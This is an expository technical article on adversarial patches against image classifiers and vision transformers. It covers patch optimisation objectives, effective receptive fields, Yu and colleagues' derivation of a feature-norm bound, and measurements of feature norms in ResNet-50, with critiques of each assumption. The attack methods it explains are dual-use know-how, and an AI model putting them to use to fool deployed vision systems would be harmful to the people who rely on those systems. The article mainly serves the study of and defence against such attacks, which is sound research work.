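# Adversarial patches and their effects on internal activations and feature norms in deep networks

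## Adversarial patches, feature maps and tokens

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a vision network err, with no limit on how visible the change is. The network is usually a classifier, a series of learned layers that takes in pixel values and returns a score for each class, such as "banana" or "toaster". Patches are a type of adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to cause a mistake. Most adversarial examples change the whole image too faintly for a person to notice, whereas a patch replaces a small part of the image and leaves the rest unchanged.

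Attackers accept a visible change mostly for practical reasons. A physical attack has to work after being printed and then captured by a camera, whatever the lighting and viewing angle. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, argue that a very small perturbation may lose its effect in this process, which is why most physical attacks on vision systems use patch-like textures instead.

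### The patch and its objective

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, write the patched image as

$$\hat{x} = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot A(p,t)$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $p$ is the patch. The operator $A(p,t)$ shifts, rotates or scales the patch and puts it in position. The mask $M$ is 1 at every pixel under the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the patch replaces the original pixels under it. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) instead adds localised noise to the pixels inside a mask. The original content stays underneath, and the aim is a change that people overlook.

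To find the patch, the attacker solves

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y}\mid \hat{x})\right]$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the class the attacker wants to see and the average runs over many images and many placements. In practice the attacker holds the network's weights fixed, computes how each pixel of the patch affects the probability of $\hat{y}$, nudges the pixels accordingly, and repeats this with another image and another placement. A pattern that depends on one particular background or position gains little from this procedure.

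Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced this attack in *Adversarial Patch*. In their demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker beside the banana, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also pasted patches of various sizes at random positions into images from ImageNet, the standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, and compared them with a picture of a real toaster. The toaster picture fooled the classifiers far less often, so the patch's effect cannot come only from showing the target object.

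In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) used a smaller region, a square of 42 by 42 pixels that covered about 2% of the image and sat near a corner, away from the main object. They also changed the objective so that each step raised the score of the target class and lowered the score of whichever class was then on top. When they fitted the square to one image and one location, Inception v3 ranked the target class first in 91% of trials and chose some wrong class in 98%. Pixel values in this trial could fall outside the range of a real image, so these squares are not printable attacks. Moving the square by a single pixel also restored the original prediction.

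The same team then trained square patches on 100 images with random positions, keeping the pixels within the valid range. On 100 new images, the target class came first in 74.1% of attempts, and the original class no longer came first in 78.9%. Such a patch is called universal because it works on many images and at many positions, whereas a single-image patch works on one picture and often in only one spot. The difference matters for evidence about mechanism, because a universal patch must produce its effect regardless of the background, while a single-image patch can exploit whatever the picture already contains. Attacks also differ in whether they are targeted, meaning that the network must predict a chosen class, or untargeted, meaning that any error counts as success. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) uses an untargeted attack, which searches for the patch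 that maximises the network's loss on the correct label.

Brown and colleagues suggested that patches work because a classifier trained to give one label per image learns to find the most salient item in the frame, and a patch is far more salient than any real object. Karmon and colleagues doubted this. For 2,800 patched images, they computed which pixel changes would undo the error and located the 42 by 42 pixel window where those changes were strongest. For patches with valid pixel values, that window overlapped the patch in at most 5.4% of cases. This counts against the saliency explanation but does not refute it, because a gradient shows where small changes would correct the output, which may not be the region that caused the error. Settling the question requires examining the values inside the network.

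### From pixels to a class score in a convolutional network

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces one number at each position, called an activation, and the numbers from one filter form a channel. Together, the channels form a feature map, a grid with one value per channel at each position. The values at a position make up its feature vector, and the Euclidean length of that vector, the square root of the sum of its squared values, is the feature norm. Later layers repeat the operation on the previous layer's map, usually producing a coarser grid with more channels.

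After the last convolutional layer many networks apply global average pooling: they average all feature vectors of the final feature map into one. A linear layer turns this average into a score for each class. For a map of $h$ by $w$ positions with feature vectors $f_{i,j}$, the score of class $y$ is

$$F(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j} f_{i,j}^{\top} w_y + b_y$$

where $w_y$ and $b_y$ are the learned weights and bias of the class. A final function, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Each position thus contributes the product $f_{i,j}^{\top} w_y$, which equals the length of the feature vector, times the length of the weight vector, times the cosine of the angle between them. A vector ten times as long as its neighbours and pointing the same way counts for as much as ten of them, and pooling itself sets no upper limit on the length.

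The number of these vectors a patch can alter depends on the receptive field, the area of the input that influences one feature vector. The theoretical receptive field is the largest area that could influence the vector, and it grows with every layer. Three layers of 3 by 3 filters give a field of 7 by 7 pixels, as *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) illustrates, and in deep networks the field can exceed the image.

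The effective receptive field is the part of the theoretical field that has a noticeable influence in practice, and it is much smaller than the whole. A pixel at the centre has more influence because it reaches the feature vector along many more paths through the layers than a pixel at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that under simplifying assumptions the influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. They also measured the effective field in a network for labelling street scenes, where the theoretical field was 505 by 505 pixels. Its diameter was about 100 pixels before training and about 150 after, or about 7% of the theoretical area. A small patch should therefore strongly change nearby feature vectors and barely affect distant ones.

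### Tokens and attention in a vision transformer

Vision transformers have no such locality built into their main operation. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into equal squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image gives 196 squares. (These squares are also called "patches" in the transformer literature, but they are unrelated to adversarial patches.) A learned linear map turns each square into a vector called a token, which has 768 values in the Base version of the model, and the network adds a learned vector that encodes the square's position. The network also has a class token, which starts with no image content. The classifier takes this token's state after the last layer as its input, so information from the image must reach the class token to affect the classification.

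Information moves between tokens through attention. Three learned matrices map every token to a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well they match, and a softmax over all keys turns the matches into positive weights that sum to one. The token then receives the average of all values under these weights. For $d_k$ numbers per query, and with $Q$, $K$ and $V$ collecting the queries, keys and values of all tokens, the operation is

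$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Several such computations, called heads, run in parallel, each with its own matrices. Because a token's attention weights sum to one, a larger weight on one key leaves less for the others. Every token can attend to every other token from the first layer, so a patch can affect the whole image immediately, whereas in a convolutional network its influence spreads only as receptive fields grow with depth.

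Each layer of the transformer adds its result to what was there before, an arrangement called a residual connection. If $z$ is the set of tokens entering a layer, the two steps are

$$z' = z + \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z'' = z' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'))$$

MSA is multi-head self-attention, MLP is a small network that processes each token separately, and LN is layer normalisation. LN normalises the copy of the tokens that each block receives, but not the sum that passes from layer to layer, so a token's norm in that sum can become very large.

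### What normalisation and clipping do to a vector's length

Networks normalise activations mainly to make training faster and more stable, and the two common methods treat an unusually long vector differently. Batch normalisation, introduced in *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015), works channel by channel. During training it subtracts the channel's mean over a batch of examples, divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. After training, the means and deviations are constants, so the operation is a fixed linear transform of each activation. If a patch makes an activation far larger than usual, it therefore stays far larger than usual. Ioffe and Szegedy deliberately preserved the absolute scale of the activations, rejecting methods that normalise within a single example because these discard it.

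Layer normalisation does discard it. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, compute the mean and deviation across the channels of one example, and in a vision transformer the computation covers one token at a time. For a token $x$ with $d$ values, mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives the form in current use:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

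The gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ are learned, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) point out in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* that, without $\varepsilon$, gain and bias, the division gives every vector a length of exactly $\sqrt{d}$. For a token with 768 values, that is about 27.7, whatever its length was before. The gain and bias then make lengths differ again, but only within limits fixed by the trained weights.

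Even when layer normalisation gives every token the same length, a patch can still do harm by changing a token's direction, because normalisation preserves the pattern of values around their mean. If one channel is enormous and the rest are near zero, that channel accounts for almost all of the normalised vector's length, and the information in the others shrinks to almost nothing.

Clipping imposes a ceiling and leaves everything below it unchanged. Clipping by value limits each activation separately, which can change the vector's direction. *PatchGuard* (2020) clips by value, but its default bounds are zero and infinity, so it sets negative values to zero and imposes no upper limit. Clipping by norm shortens any vector whose length exceeds a threshold while preserving its direction, as in the feature norm clipping of Yu and colleagues.

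### Threat models and accuracy

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and may change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network, including its weights and intermediate activations, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker lacks this access. Brown and colleagues simulated a black-box attack by optimising a patch on four networks and testing it on a fifth.

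In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises the attack with full knowledge of the defence. Yu and colleagues used this method to test Local Gradient Smoothing, a defence that dampens abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels before the image enters the network. When the attacker computed gradients through both the smoothing step and the network, ResNet-50 correctly classified 1.0% of images with Brown-style patches, compared with 0.3% with no defence.

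These percentages are robust accuracy (also called adversarial accuracy), the share of attacked images that the network classifies correctly. Clean accuracy is the share for unaltered images, which was 76.1% for the undefended ResNet-50 in the same trial. A defence can raise one while lowering the other, so neither figure is very informative alone. Robust accuracy also depends on the patch's size and placement and on the quality of the attack. A measured value is an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the best possible patch of that size, so a stronger attack could lower it.

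An adversarial patch can decide a network's output while covering a few per cent of the image or less. Karmon and colleagues altered 2% of the image, which corresponds to about one position in a final feature map of 7 by 7. Lovisotto and colleagues drove the robust accuracy of a vision transformer on ImageNet as low as 0% with patches on 0.5% of the input, roughly one image square out of 196. In both cases, the remaining positions or tokens still hold the evidence for the right answer, and the network still averages over them or attends to them.

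## The mathematical argument for large features in convolutional networks

Global average pooling weights all feature vectors equally, so a small patch, which mainly changes the vectors near it, has to outweigh the evidence in all the others. Yu and colleagues formalized this intuition by deriving a lower bound on the incremental feature norm ratio, which is the largest change the patch makes to any feature vector divided by the mean feature norm of the clean image. They first estimate how the patch's influence falls off across the feature map, then work out how strong that influence must be to change the predicted class.

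### How influence spreads through the layers

The argument starts from the effective receptive field. Luo and colleagues measure a pixel's influence by the partial derivative $\partial y_{0,0}/\partial x_{i,j}$, the rate at which the central output unit changes with the pixel at $(i,j)$. Their simplest case is a stack of $n$ convolutional layers with one channel, no nonlinearity and filters whose weights all equal one. The derivative starts as a single spike at the output, and each layer spreads it over neighbouring positions as it is traced backwards. In one dimension, with filters two pixels wide, two layers give the pattern 1, 2, 1 and three give 1, 3, 3, 1. These are the binomial coefficients, which approach a bell curve as the number of layers grows.

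Other positive weights lead to the same shape. If the weights of a filter add up to one, they can serve as the probabilities of a random step, and the influence of a pixel at distance $t$ equals the probability that $n$ such steps add up to $t$. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent steps is approximately Gaussian. With equal weights in filters $k$ pixels wide, its standard deviation is

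$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

Twenty layers of 3 by 3 filters have a theoretical receptive field 41 pixels wide, but the effective receptive field has a standard deviation of less than 4 pixels. The gap widens with depth because the effective field grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows linearly.

This proof does not cover trained networks, whose weights can be negative and differ from layer to layer. For random weights with mean zero, the expected derivative is zero everywhere, and Luo and colleagues show that its variance has the Gaussian shape. Their extension to ReLU, the common operation that sets negative activations to zero, also assumes that the pattern of active units is independent of the weights. In their tests on artificially constructed networks, the field grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.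 *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) derives the same square-root growth by treating each layer as a step of diffusion, but this derivation also requires uniform filters.

Trained networks match the predicted Gaussian shape better than the predicted growth law. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* reports average gradients for nine ImageNet-trained networks of the ResNet family, with 224-pixel inputs and a final map of 7 by 7. For ResNet-50, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 65 pixels horizontally and 62 vertically fitted the result well ($R^2$ = 0.945). ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 are much deeper, yet their fields were slightly narrower, at about 60 pixels. The fit was imperfect partly because odd-sized filters that move two pixels at a time create a checkerboard of weak and strong pixels. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment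 for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) also applies the Gaussian model to ResNet-50 and finds, over 5,000 photographs, that the field widens from stage to stage roughly in line with the downsampling.

### From gradients to a change in the feature map

Let $\Delta_{i,j}$ be the change in the feature vector at position $(i,j)$ of the final map when the patched image $\hat{x}$ replaces the clean image $x$. For channel $k$, Yu and colleagues write the change as

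$$\Delta_{i,j,k} = \left(\int_0^1 \nabla f_{i,j,k}\big(x+\gamma(\hat{x}-x)\big)\,d\gamma\right)\cdot(\hat{x}-x)$$

The formula describes fading the patch into the image as $\gamma$ rises from 0 to 1. At each stage the gradient gives how fast the activation changes with the pixels, and the integral adds up these changes. Any other path from $x$ to $\hat{x}$ would give the same total, but along a straight line the integral is an average of gradients. The calculation is exact up to this point.

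Yu and colleagues then replace the average gradient with the effective receptive field, shifted so that its centre lies over position $(i,j)$. Because $\hat{x}-x$ is zero outside the patch, only pixels under the patch contribute. The length of the change is then proportional to

$$s_{i,j} = \sum G_{i,j}\odot(\hat{x}-x)$$

where $G_{i,j}$ is the shifted Gaussian and the sum runs over all pixels. Across the map, $s_{i,j}$ is a weighted sum of Gaussians of equal width, one centred on each pixel of the patch. For a patch much smaller than the image, this is close to a single Gaussian around the patch.

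This substitution goes beyond what Luo and colleagues proved. They averaged over ordinary inputs, but the images along the path contain a partly or fully visible adversarial patch, which an attacker has optimised to produce unusual activations. In a ReLU network the gradient depends on which units are active, so the average along the path can differ from the average over ordinary inputs. Also, if the derivative averages to about zero, a Gaussian can describe only its typical magnitude, and positive and negative terms in the sum could cancel. Optimisation works against this cancellation because it moves each pixel in the direction that helps the attack. The formula is therefore easier to defend as an outline of how large the change can be at each position than as an estimate of the change itself.

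Yu and colleagues also use one gradient map for all channels. Taken literally, this would make every channel change by the same amount, so the change could not be steered in a direction that favours the target class. The rest of the derivation needs only the weaker condition that the change falls off with distance in the same way in every channel, though its size may differ between channels.

Yu and colleagues justify averaging over images by assuming that the change hardly depends on the image. They take this idea from *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), in which Zhang, Benz and colleagues added perturbations covering the whole image to a photograph and compared the network VGG19's class scores for the photograph, the perturbation and their sum. With a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion", the scores for the sum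 correlated strongly with those for the perturbation and hardly at all with those for the photograph. An untargeted universal perturbation dominated less clearly. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the perturbation to a single image, the scores for the sum correlated more strongly with those for the photograph than with those for the perturbation, although the network still misclassified the result.

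That supports a claim about patches only indirectly, because Zhang and colleagues examined class scores rather than feature vectors and added their perturbations to the image. A patch replaces pixels, so the difference $\hat{x}-x$ always depends on what the patch covers. The assumption is plausible for a universal patch but much less so for a patch fitted to one image.

### The condition for success and the resulting bound

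For the attack to succeed, the target class $t$ must outscore the true class $y$ after pooling:

$$\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j}(f_{i,j}+\Delta_{i,j})^{\top}(w_t-w_y)+b_t-b_y>0$$

Here $f_{i,j}$ are the clean feature vectors. Yu and colleagues ignore the biases $b$. They also ignore the target class's score on the clean image, which they take to be close to zero compared with the true class's score, and they assume that the target's weight vector is no longer than the true class's. Writing the remaining products as lengths and cosines then gives the condition

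$$\sum_{i,j}\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert\big[\cos(\Delta_{i,j},w_t)-\cos(\Delta_{i,j},w_y)\big] > \sum_{i,j}\lVert f_{i,j}\rVert\cos(f_{i,j},w_y)$$

The left side is the advantage the patch gives the target over the true class, and the right side is the clean image's evidence for the true class. Yu and colleagues set the cosine terms on both sides to their maximum values. The maximum on the right is 1, reached when the feature vectors point exactly along the true class's weights. The maximum on the left is $\sqrt{2}$ if the two weight vectors are orthogonal, reached when the change points equally towards the target's weights and away from the true class's, with cosines of about 0.71 and −0.71. The condition then simplifies to $\sqrt{2}\sum\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert > \sum\lVert f_{i,j}\rVert$, so the norms of the changes must add up to more than about 71% of the summed clean feature norms.

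The values $s_{i,j}$ determine what share of that total falls on the most affected position. This turns the condition on the total into a bound on the peak, the incremental feature norm ratio $R$:

$$R=\frac{\max_{i,j}\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert}{\text{mean}_{i,j}\lVert f_{i,j}\rVert} > \frac{hw}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{\max_{i,j}s_{i,j}}{\sum_{i,j}s_{i,j}}$$

A successful patch needs a change of this size, but the formula doesn't show whether the network can produce one. Borkar, Heide and Karam (2020) prove in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* that the largest possible change in a filter's activations is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of its weights. An attacker can therefore cause the largest changes in filters where this sum is largest.

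### A worked example on a 7 by 7 map

ResNet-50 turns a 224 by 224 image into a final map of 7 by 7 cells, each representing a step of 32 pixels. With 49 cells, the first factor of the bound is $49/\sqrt{2}$, or about 35. If the whole change were in one cell, it would have to be about 35 times as long as the mean clean feature vector, because pooling averages it with 48 unchanged vectors. If the change were spread equally over all 49 cells, each would hold 1/49 of the total and the bound would be about 0.7.

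Yu and colleagues measured an effective receptive field with a radius of 71 pixels and calculated a bound of 2.2, which held for 99.2% of the images they tested. This bound corresponds to a change spread evenly over roughly 16 cells, although the patch covered only 5% of the image, or about two and a half cells. The change extends beyond the patch because the receptive field is wide. If 71 pixels is one standard deviation and the patch is a single point, the change still has 90% of its peak size one cell away, 67% two cells away and 40% three cells away. The influence of a patch in ResNet-50 therefore fades gradually and reaches much of the map.

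Adding up these values gives the bound for any placement. In the table, the number of cells is the total change divided by the change at the peak.

| Distribution of the change | Equivalent number of cells | Lower bound on the ratio |
|---|---:|---:|
| One cell only | 1 | 34.6 |
| Gaussian, patch on a corner cell | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| Value calculated by Yu and colleagues | about 16 | 2.2 |
| Gaussian, patch on the central cell | 24.4 | 1.4 |
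| Equal in all cells | 49 | 0.7 |

A patch in the corner needs a larger peak than one in the centre, because part of its Gaussian lies beyond the edge of the map. The calculated value of 2.2 for patches at random positions falls between the two. In networks designed to have small receptive fields, the required peak is closer to the value in the top row.

The ratio measures the change in a feature vector, and the patched vector itself can be considerably shorter than this change. Suppose a clean vector has length 1 and points along the true class's weights, and the patch adds a change of length 2.2 in the most effective direction. Part of the change cancels the clean vector, so the patched vector has a length of about 1.65. For a patch on the central cell, where the bound is 1.4, the patched vector would be no longer than the clean one. In the last row of the table, every vector would shrink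 to a length of 0.7 at the point where the two classes tie.

The bound alone therefore does not prove that every successful patch produces an unusually long feature vector in ResNet-50. Two aspects of real attacks push the norms higher. A patch is unlikely to shift the features in exactly the ideal direction, so it needs a larger change to achieve the same effect. The attacker also maximises the probability of the target class, which rewards raising that class's score far beyond a tie with the next-highest class.

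### How far the bound depends on its assumptions

The cosines matter most, and the errors in the two assumed values change the bound in opposite directions. A patch that adds evidence for the target without reducing the evidence for the true class has a cosine difference of 1 instead of $\sqrt{2}$, which raises the bound from 2.2 to 3.1. Clean feature vectors do not align perfectly with the true class's weights, especially over the background. If their average cosine, weighted by length, were 0.5, the bound would drop to 1.1. A strict lower bound would combine the best case for the attacker with the weakest clean evidence, whereas Yu and colleagues use the highest value for both. They acknowledge that neither limit is generally reached, and defend the ratio between them by its agreement with experiment. The 2.2 is therefore an estimate that measurements support, and a successful patch could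 fall below it without contradicting the mathematics.

Yu and colleagues say that orthogonal class weights are a good approximation in commonly used networks. The approximation is least plausible for similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. The target class then also scores well on the clean image, which violates a second assumption. If the two weight vectors have a cosine of 0.5 and everything else stays at its limit, the bound falls to about 1.6. Untargeted attacks benefit most, because any wrong class will do and the runner-up may be only slightly behind. The derivation assumes that the patch must overcome the true class's entire score. This is reasonable for a patch that must make the network classify every image as a toaster, but it overstates what is needed for an image that the network barely classifies correctly.

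The assumption about the lengths of the weight vectors is harder to justify. Yu and colleagues argue that the attacker can choose the target class freely. But a universal patch has one target class and is applied to images from many true classes, so the target's weight vector is shorter than the true class's in every case only if it is the shortest of all. An attacker would also rather choose a class with a long weight vector, since the same change in the features then adds more to its score. A target vector 1.5 times as long as the true class's lowers the bound to about 1.7. The biases have a smaller effect. If they favour the target by a tenth of the true class's clean score, the bound drops by a tenth.

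This calculation changes little when the patch is not small compared with the image. Yu and colleagues tried a patch of the same area but four times as wide as it was high, covering more than 44% of the image's width. A strip 100 pixels wide broadens a Gaussian of 71 pixels to only about 77, because the field is already wide. This is consistent with their results for feature norm clipping, their defence, whose robust accuracy fell only from 58.3% to 55.4% against this shape. Those results are indirect evidence, since they concern the defence and not the norms.

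Newer architectures could undermine the argument by widening the effective receptive field. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) compares ResNet-101 with RepLKNet-31, a network built around very large filters, on images enlarged to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. 99% of the influence on the central feature vector came from less than a quarter of the image area in ResNet-101, compared with 98.6% of the area in RepLKNet-31. As the influence becomes more uniform, the bound approaches 0.7, at which a successful patch need not lengthen any feature vector.

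Not all recent designs go that far. *Convolutional Networks with Oriented 1D Kernels* (2023) finds that the field of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, remains concentrated around its centre, while a variant with long, thin filters has a much wider one. The design in *UniConvNet* (2025) enlarges the field while keeping it close to Gaussian. The derivation would still apply to such a network, but the bound would be lower. Yu and colleagues found that calculation and measurement agreed for ResNet, Inception and MobileNet models, but they did not test these newer designs.

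### Earlier layers and the inverse of a convolution

The bound applies only to the final map, because no other map feeds directly into the pooling step. Yu and colleagues extend the argument to earlier layers by working backwards one convolution at a time. They reason that if a convolution's output changes strongly at the patch, its input probably does too, as long as undoing the convolution leaves the change in roughly the same place.

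They study this in one dimension. A filter with weights $w[m]$ has an inverse that recovers the input from the output, and its z-transform, a standard way of writing a filter as a function of a variable $z$, is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_m w[m]z^{-m}}=\sum_s \frac{q_s}{1-v_s z^{-1}}$$

Each term on the right corresponds to a response that decays exponentially to one side, at a rate set by $v_s$. For example, a filter with weights 1 and 0.5 has the inverse 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on. A spike in the filter's output therefore traces back to a narrow region of its input. Yu and colleagues found that, for randomly chosen filters, the average decay distance was about the filter's width.

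The inverse does not decay when some $v_s$ has an absolute value of exactly 1. For example, a filter with weights 1 and 1 has the inverse 1, −1, 1, −1, which continues forever without shrinking. Every filter with equal weights has this problem, including those in Luo and colleagues' simplest derivation of the Gaussian field. A randomly drawn filter will almost never have such a $v_s$, but a trained smoothing filter can come close, and its inverse then decays slowly.

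The step from one dimension to two is also weaker than it appears. Yu and colleagues point out that any two-dimensional filter is a sum of products of one-dimensional filters. But the inverse of a sum is not the sum of the inverses, so the reduction works only when the filter is a single product. Real layers also have no inverse that can recover the input exactly, because ReLU discards negative values and layers that move two pixels at a time discard positions.

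For these reasons, the extension supports a qualitative expectation but does not give a numerical minimum. It makes a concentrated change in earlier layers plausible, but does not show that the change is large compared with the clean features there. In Yu and colleagues' measurements, the ratio is smaller in layers closer to the input.

### Cases outside the derivation

The factor of 49 in the example comes entirely from global average pooling. VGG16, which Brown and colleagues used for their banana and toaster demonstration, instead passes the final map to fully connected layers with separate weights for each position. A patch could therefore succeed by altering heavily weighted positions. Under global max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each channel, a patch would need to exceed the strongest clean activation, regardless of the number of other cells.

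Both halves of the argument change for vision transformers. Attention spans the whole image, so no Gaussian receptive field limits how far a patch's influence spreads. Attention weights also depend on the input, whereas average pooling uses fixed weights. Lovisotto and colleagues identify attention itself as a vulnerability because an attacker can target these weights.

Object detectors, which locate and label several objects in one image, usually score many regions instead of computing one average over the map. A patch may therefore need only to outweigh the evidence within one region or suppress a single detection. Yu, Chen and colleagues later developed their defence further in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing* (2025). The related *FNS* code, published by jschenthu, includes attacks on a detector with patches that cover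 8% of the image. These attacks can test whether the defence carries over to detectors, but the bound for pooled classifiers does not predict the results.

Only part of the derivation applies to patches fitted to a single image. The pooling condition still holds, because any local change must outweigh the remaining feature vectors whatever the attacker optimised it for. But the claim that the change hardly depends on the image no longer holds, so neither does the justification for using an average gradient. The attacker can also exploit a small margin between classes in that image. Yu and colleagues found that clipping remained fairly effective against single-image patches, with a robust accuracy of 50.6% compared with 58.3% for universal ones, and wrote that the reason needs further investigation. The pooling condition may explain this result, but testing that would require measuring the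 feature norms that single-image patches produce.

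## Measurements of feature norms in convolutional networks

The bound of 2.2 applies to the change in a feature vector, not its final length. To measure the final length, researchers have to run patched images through the network and record the activations. Yu and colleagues did this in 2021, and their layer-by-layer figures for feature norms under a patch attack remain the most detailed.

### The measuring procedure

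Researchers usually measure a classifier's feature norms at the final feature map, because pooling acts on it directly. Earlier maps show how a patch's effect builds up. The norms can differ before and after a ReLU or normalisation step, since both can change a vector's length.

The next step is to compute the feature norm at every position of the map. The resulting norm map can be laid over the image to see which values belong to the patch. Some studies use similar quantities that are not quite interchangeable with the norm. Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, add up the squared activations without taking the square root, so a vector three times as long as its neighbours gets a value nine times as large. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, add up the activations without squaring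 them, which gives larger values to vectors spread over many channels. A vector of length 1 adds up to 1 if all of it is in one channel, but to 10 if it is spread equally over a hundred.

In an experiment, the feature norms of a patched image can be compared with those of the same image without the patch. Subtracting the two feature maps gives the change at each position, and dividing the largest change by the mean norm of the clean map gives the incremental feature norm ratio. This requires the original image and access to the network's activations. The comparison shows exactly what replacing those pixels did, but some of the change comes from hiding whatever was under the patch. Placing a plain square or an ordinary picture in the same position would show how much.

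Outside the laboratory, there is usually no unpatched copy of the same image for comparison, so the baseline has to come from other images. In *LanCe*, Xu, Yu and Chen (2019) run a standard dataset through the network and record the average activations of the last convolutional layer for each predicted class. Some detectors instead use Z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations an activation is above its clean mean. These reference statistics require a representative set of clean images and are valid only for the network that produced them. They can show that an image is unusual, but not that a patch is the reason, because ordinary photographs also contain long feature vectors. In Yu and colleagues' norm maps, clipping shortened vectors in a clean image too.

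The choice of statistic determines what such a comparison can detect. For audio, Xu and colleagues use one minus the Pearson correlation between the observed activations and the reference. This measures changes in the pattern across channels but not changes in overall scale, so activations ten times as strong as the reference, in the same proportions, would count as normal.

### Results for ResNet-50

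Yu and colleagues used Karmon and colleagues' LaVAN method to make a universal patch covering 5% of the image, and pasted it at random positions on ImageNet photographs. They compared the feature maps of each patched image with those of its clean version after the last block of each of ResNet-50's four stages. The map sizes below assume a 224 by 224 pixel input.

| Layer | Size of the map | Positions under the patch | Mean ratio |
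|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conv2-3 | 56 × 56 | about 157 | 1.05 |
| Conv3-4 | 28 × 28 | about 39 | 1.80 |
| Conv4-6 | 14 × 14 | about 10 | 2.98 |
| Conv5-3 (final map) | 7 × 7 | about 2.5 | 3.39 |

The ratio more than triples from the first stage to the last, but the rows are not strictly comparable. Shallow maps have many positions, and their values vary sharply from one position to the next, so Yu and colleagues replaced the maximum change there with the mean change at the centre of the patch. Because a mean cannot exceed the maximum over the same positions, the shallow figures are lower than the original definition would give, and some of the increase may come from the switch to the mean.

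A ratio of 1.05 is also not evidence of an unusually long vector. Two vectors of equal length differ by 1.05 times that length if the angle between them is about 63 degrees, and an ordinary picture pasted over the background could well cause such a change. The later ratios are too large for this explanation. Each block of ResNet-50 ends in a ReLU, so its output has no negative values and the angle between two output vectors is at most 90 degrees. Two vectors of equal length can then differ by at most 1.41 times that length. If the clean vector at the patch has the mean length, the patched vector is at least 1.5 times as long as the mean at a ratio of 1.80, and at least 3.2 times as long at a ratio of 3.39.

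Yu and colleagues confirmed this for the final map by comparing histograms of the largest norm in each clean image and in each patched image. The two histograms were clearly separated. This is a stricter test than a comparison with the mean, because a clean image's longest vector often belongs to a prominent object. The patch therefore produced longer vectors than ordinary objects do, which does not follow from the derivation of the bound.

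The bound held for 99.2% of the tested images, which supports the derivation but only weakly tests the value 2.2. The mean ratio was 3.39, and a bound of 1.5 would have held at least as often. A stricter test would weaken the patch step by step and record the ratio at which each image returns to its correct class. If the derivation is right, those ratios should cluster just above the value calculated for the patch's position.

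The average of 3.39 fits the account of how a patch dominates global average pooling. Over the equivalent of 16 cells, the changes add up to about 54 times the mean clean norm, slightly more than the summed norms of the map's 49 clean vectors.

### Other measurements and newer networks

Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Carpet-bombing patch*, examined the same stage of ResNet-50 with a different attack. They placed a 50 by 50 pixel patch in the top-left corner of the image and optimised it, without using class labels, to make the features outside the patch area differ as much as possible from those of the clean image. The patch reduced accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet images from 76.06% to 0.69%.

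The comparison attack was a faint noise pattern optimised over the whole image with a similar feature-based objective. The patch changed the feature norms about eight times as much as the noise did. Since the objective rewards large changes, this figure does not show how much a patch optimised only for misclassification would change them. The noise still lowered accuracy to 16.13%, so a network can fail with much smaller changes in its feature norms. Because the noise alters every position in the feature map, it does not need a large change in one corner to outweigh the rest.

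For each of 1,000 images, Labarbarie and colleagues listed the fifty channels that changed most. With the patch, 4.5% of all channels were on the list for at least half of the images, compared with 0.7% for the noise. The final map of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so 4.5% is about 92, and these must have filled most of the fifty places in a typical image. The patch therefore changes much the same small group of channels regardless of the photograph, which supports Yu and colleagues' assumption that the change depends little on the image.

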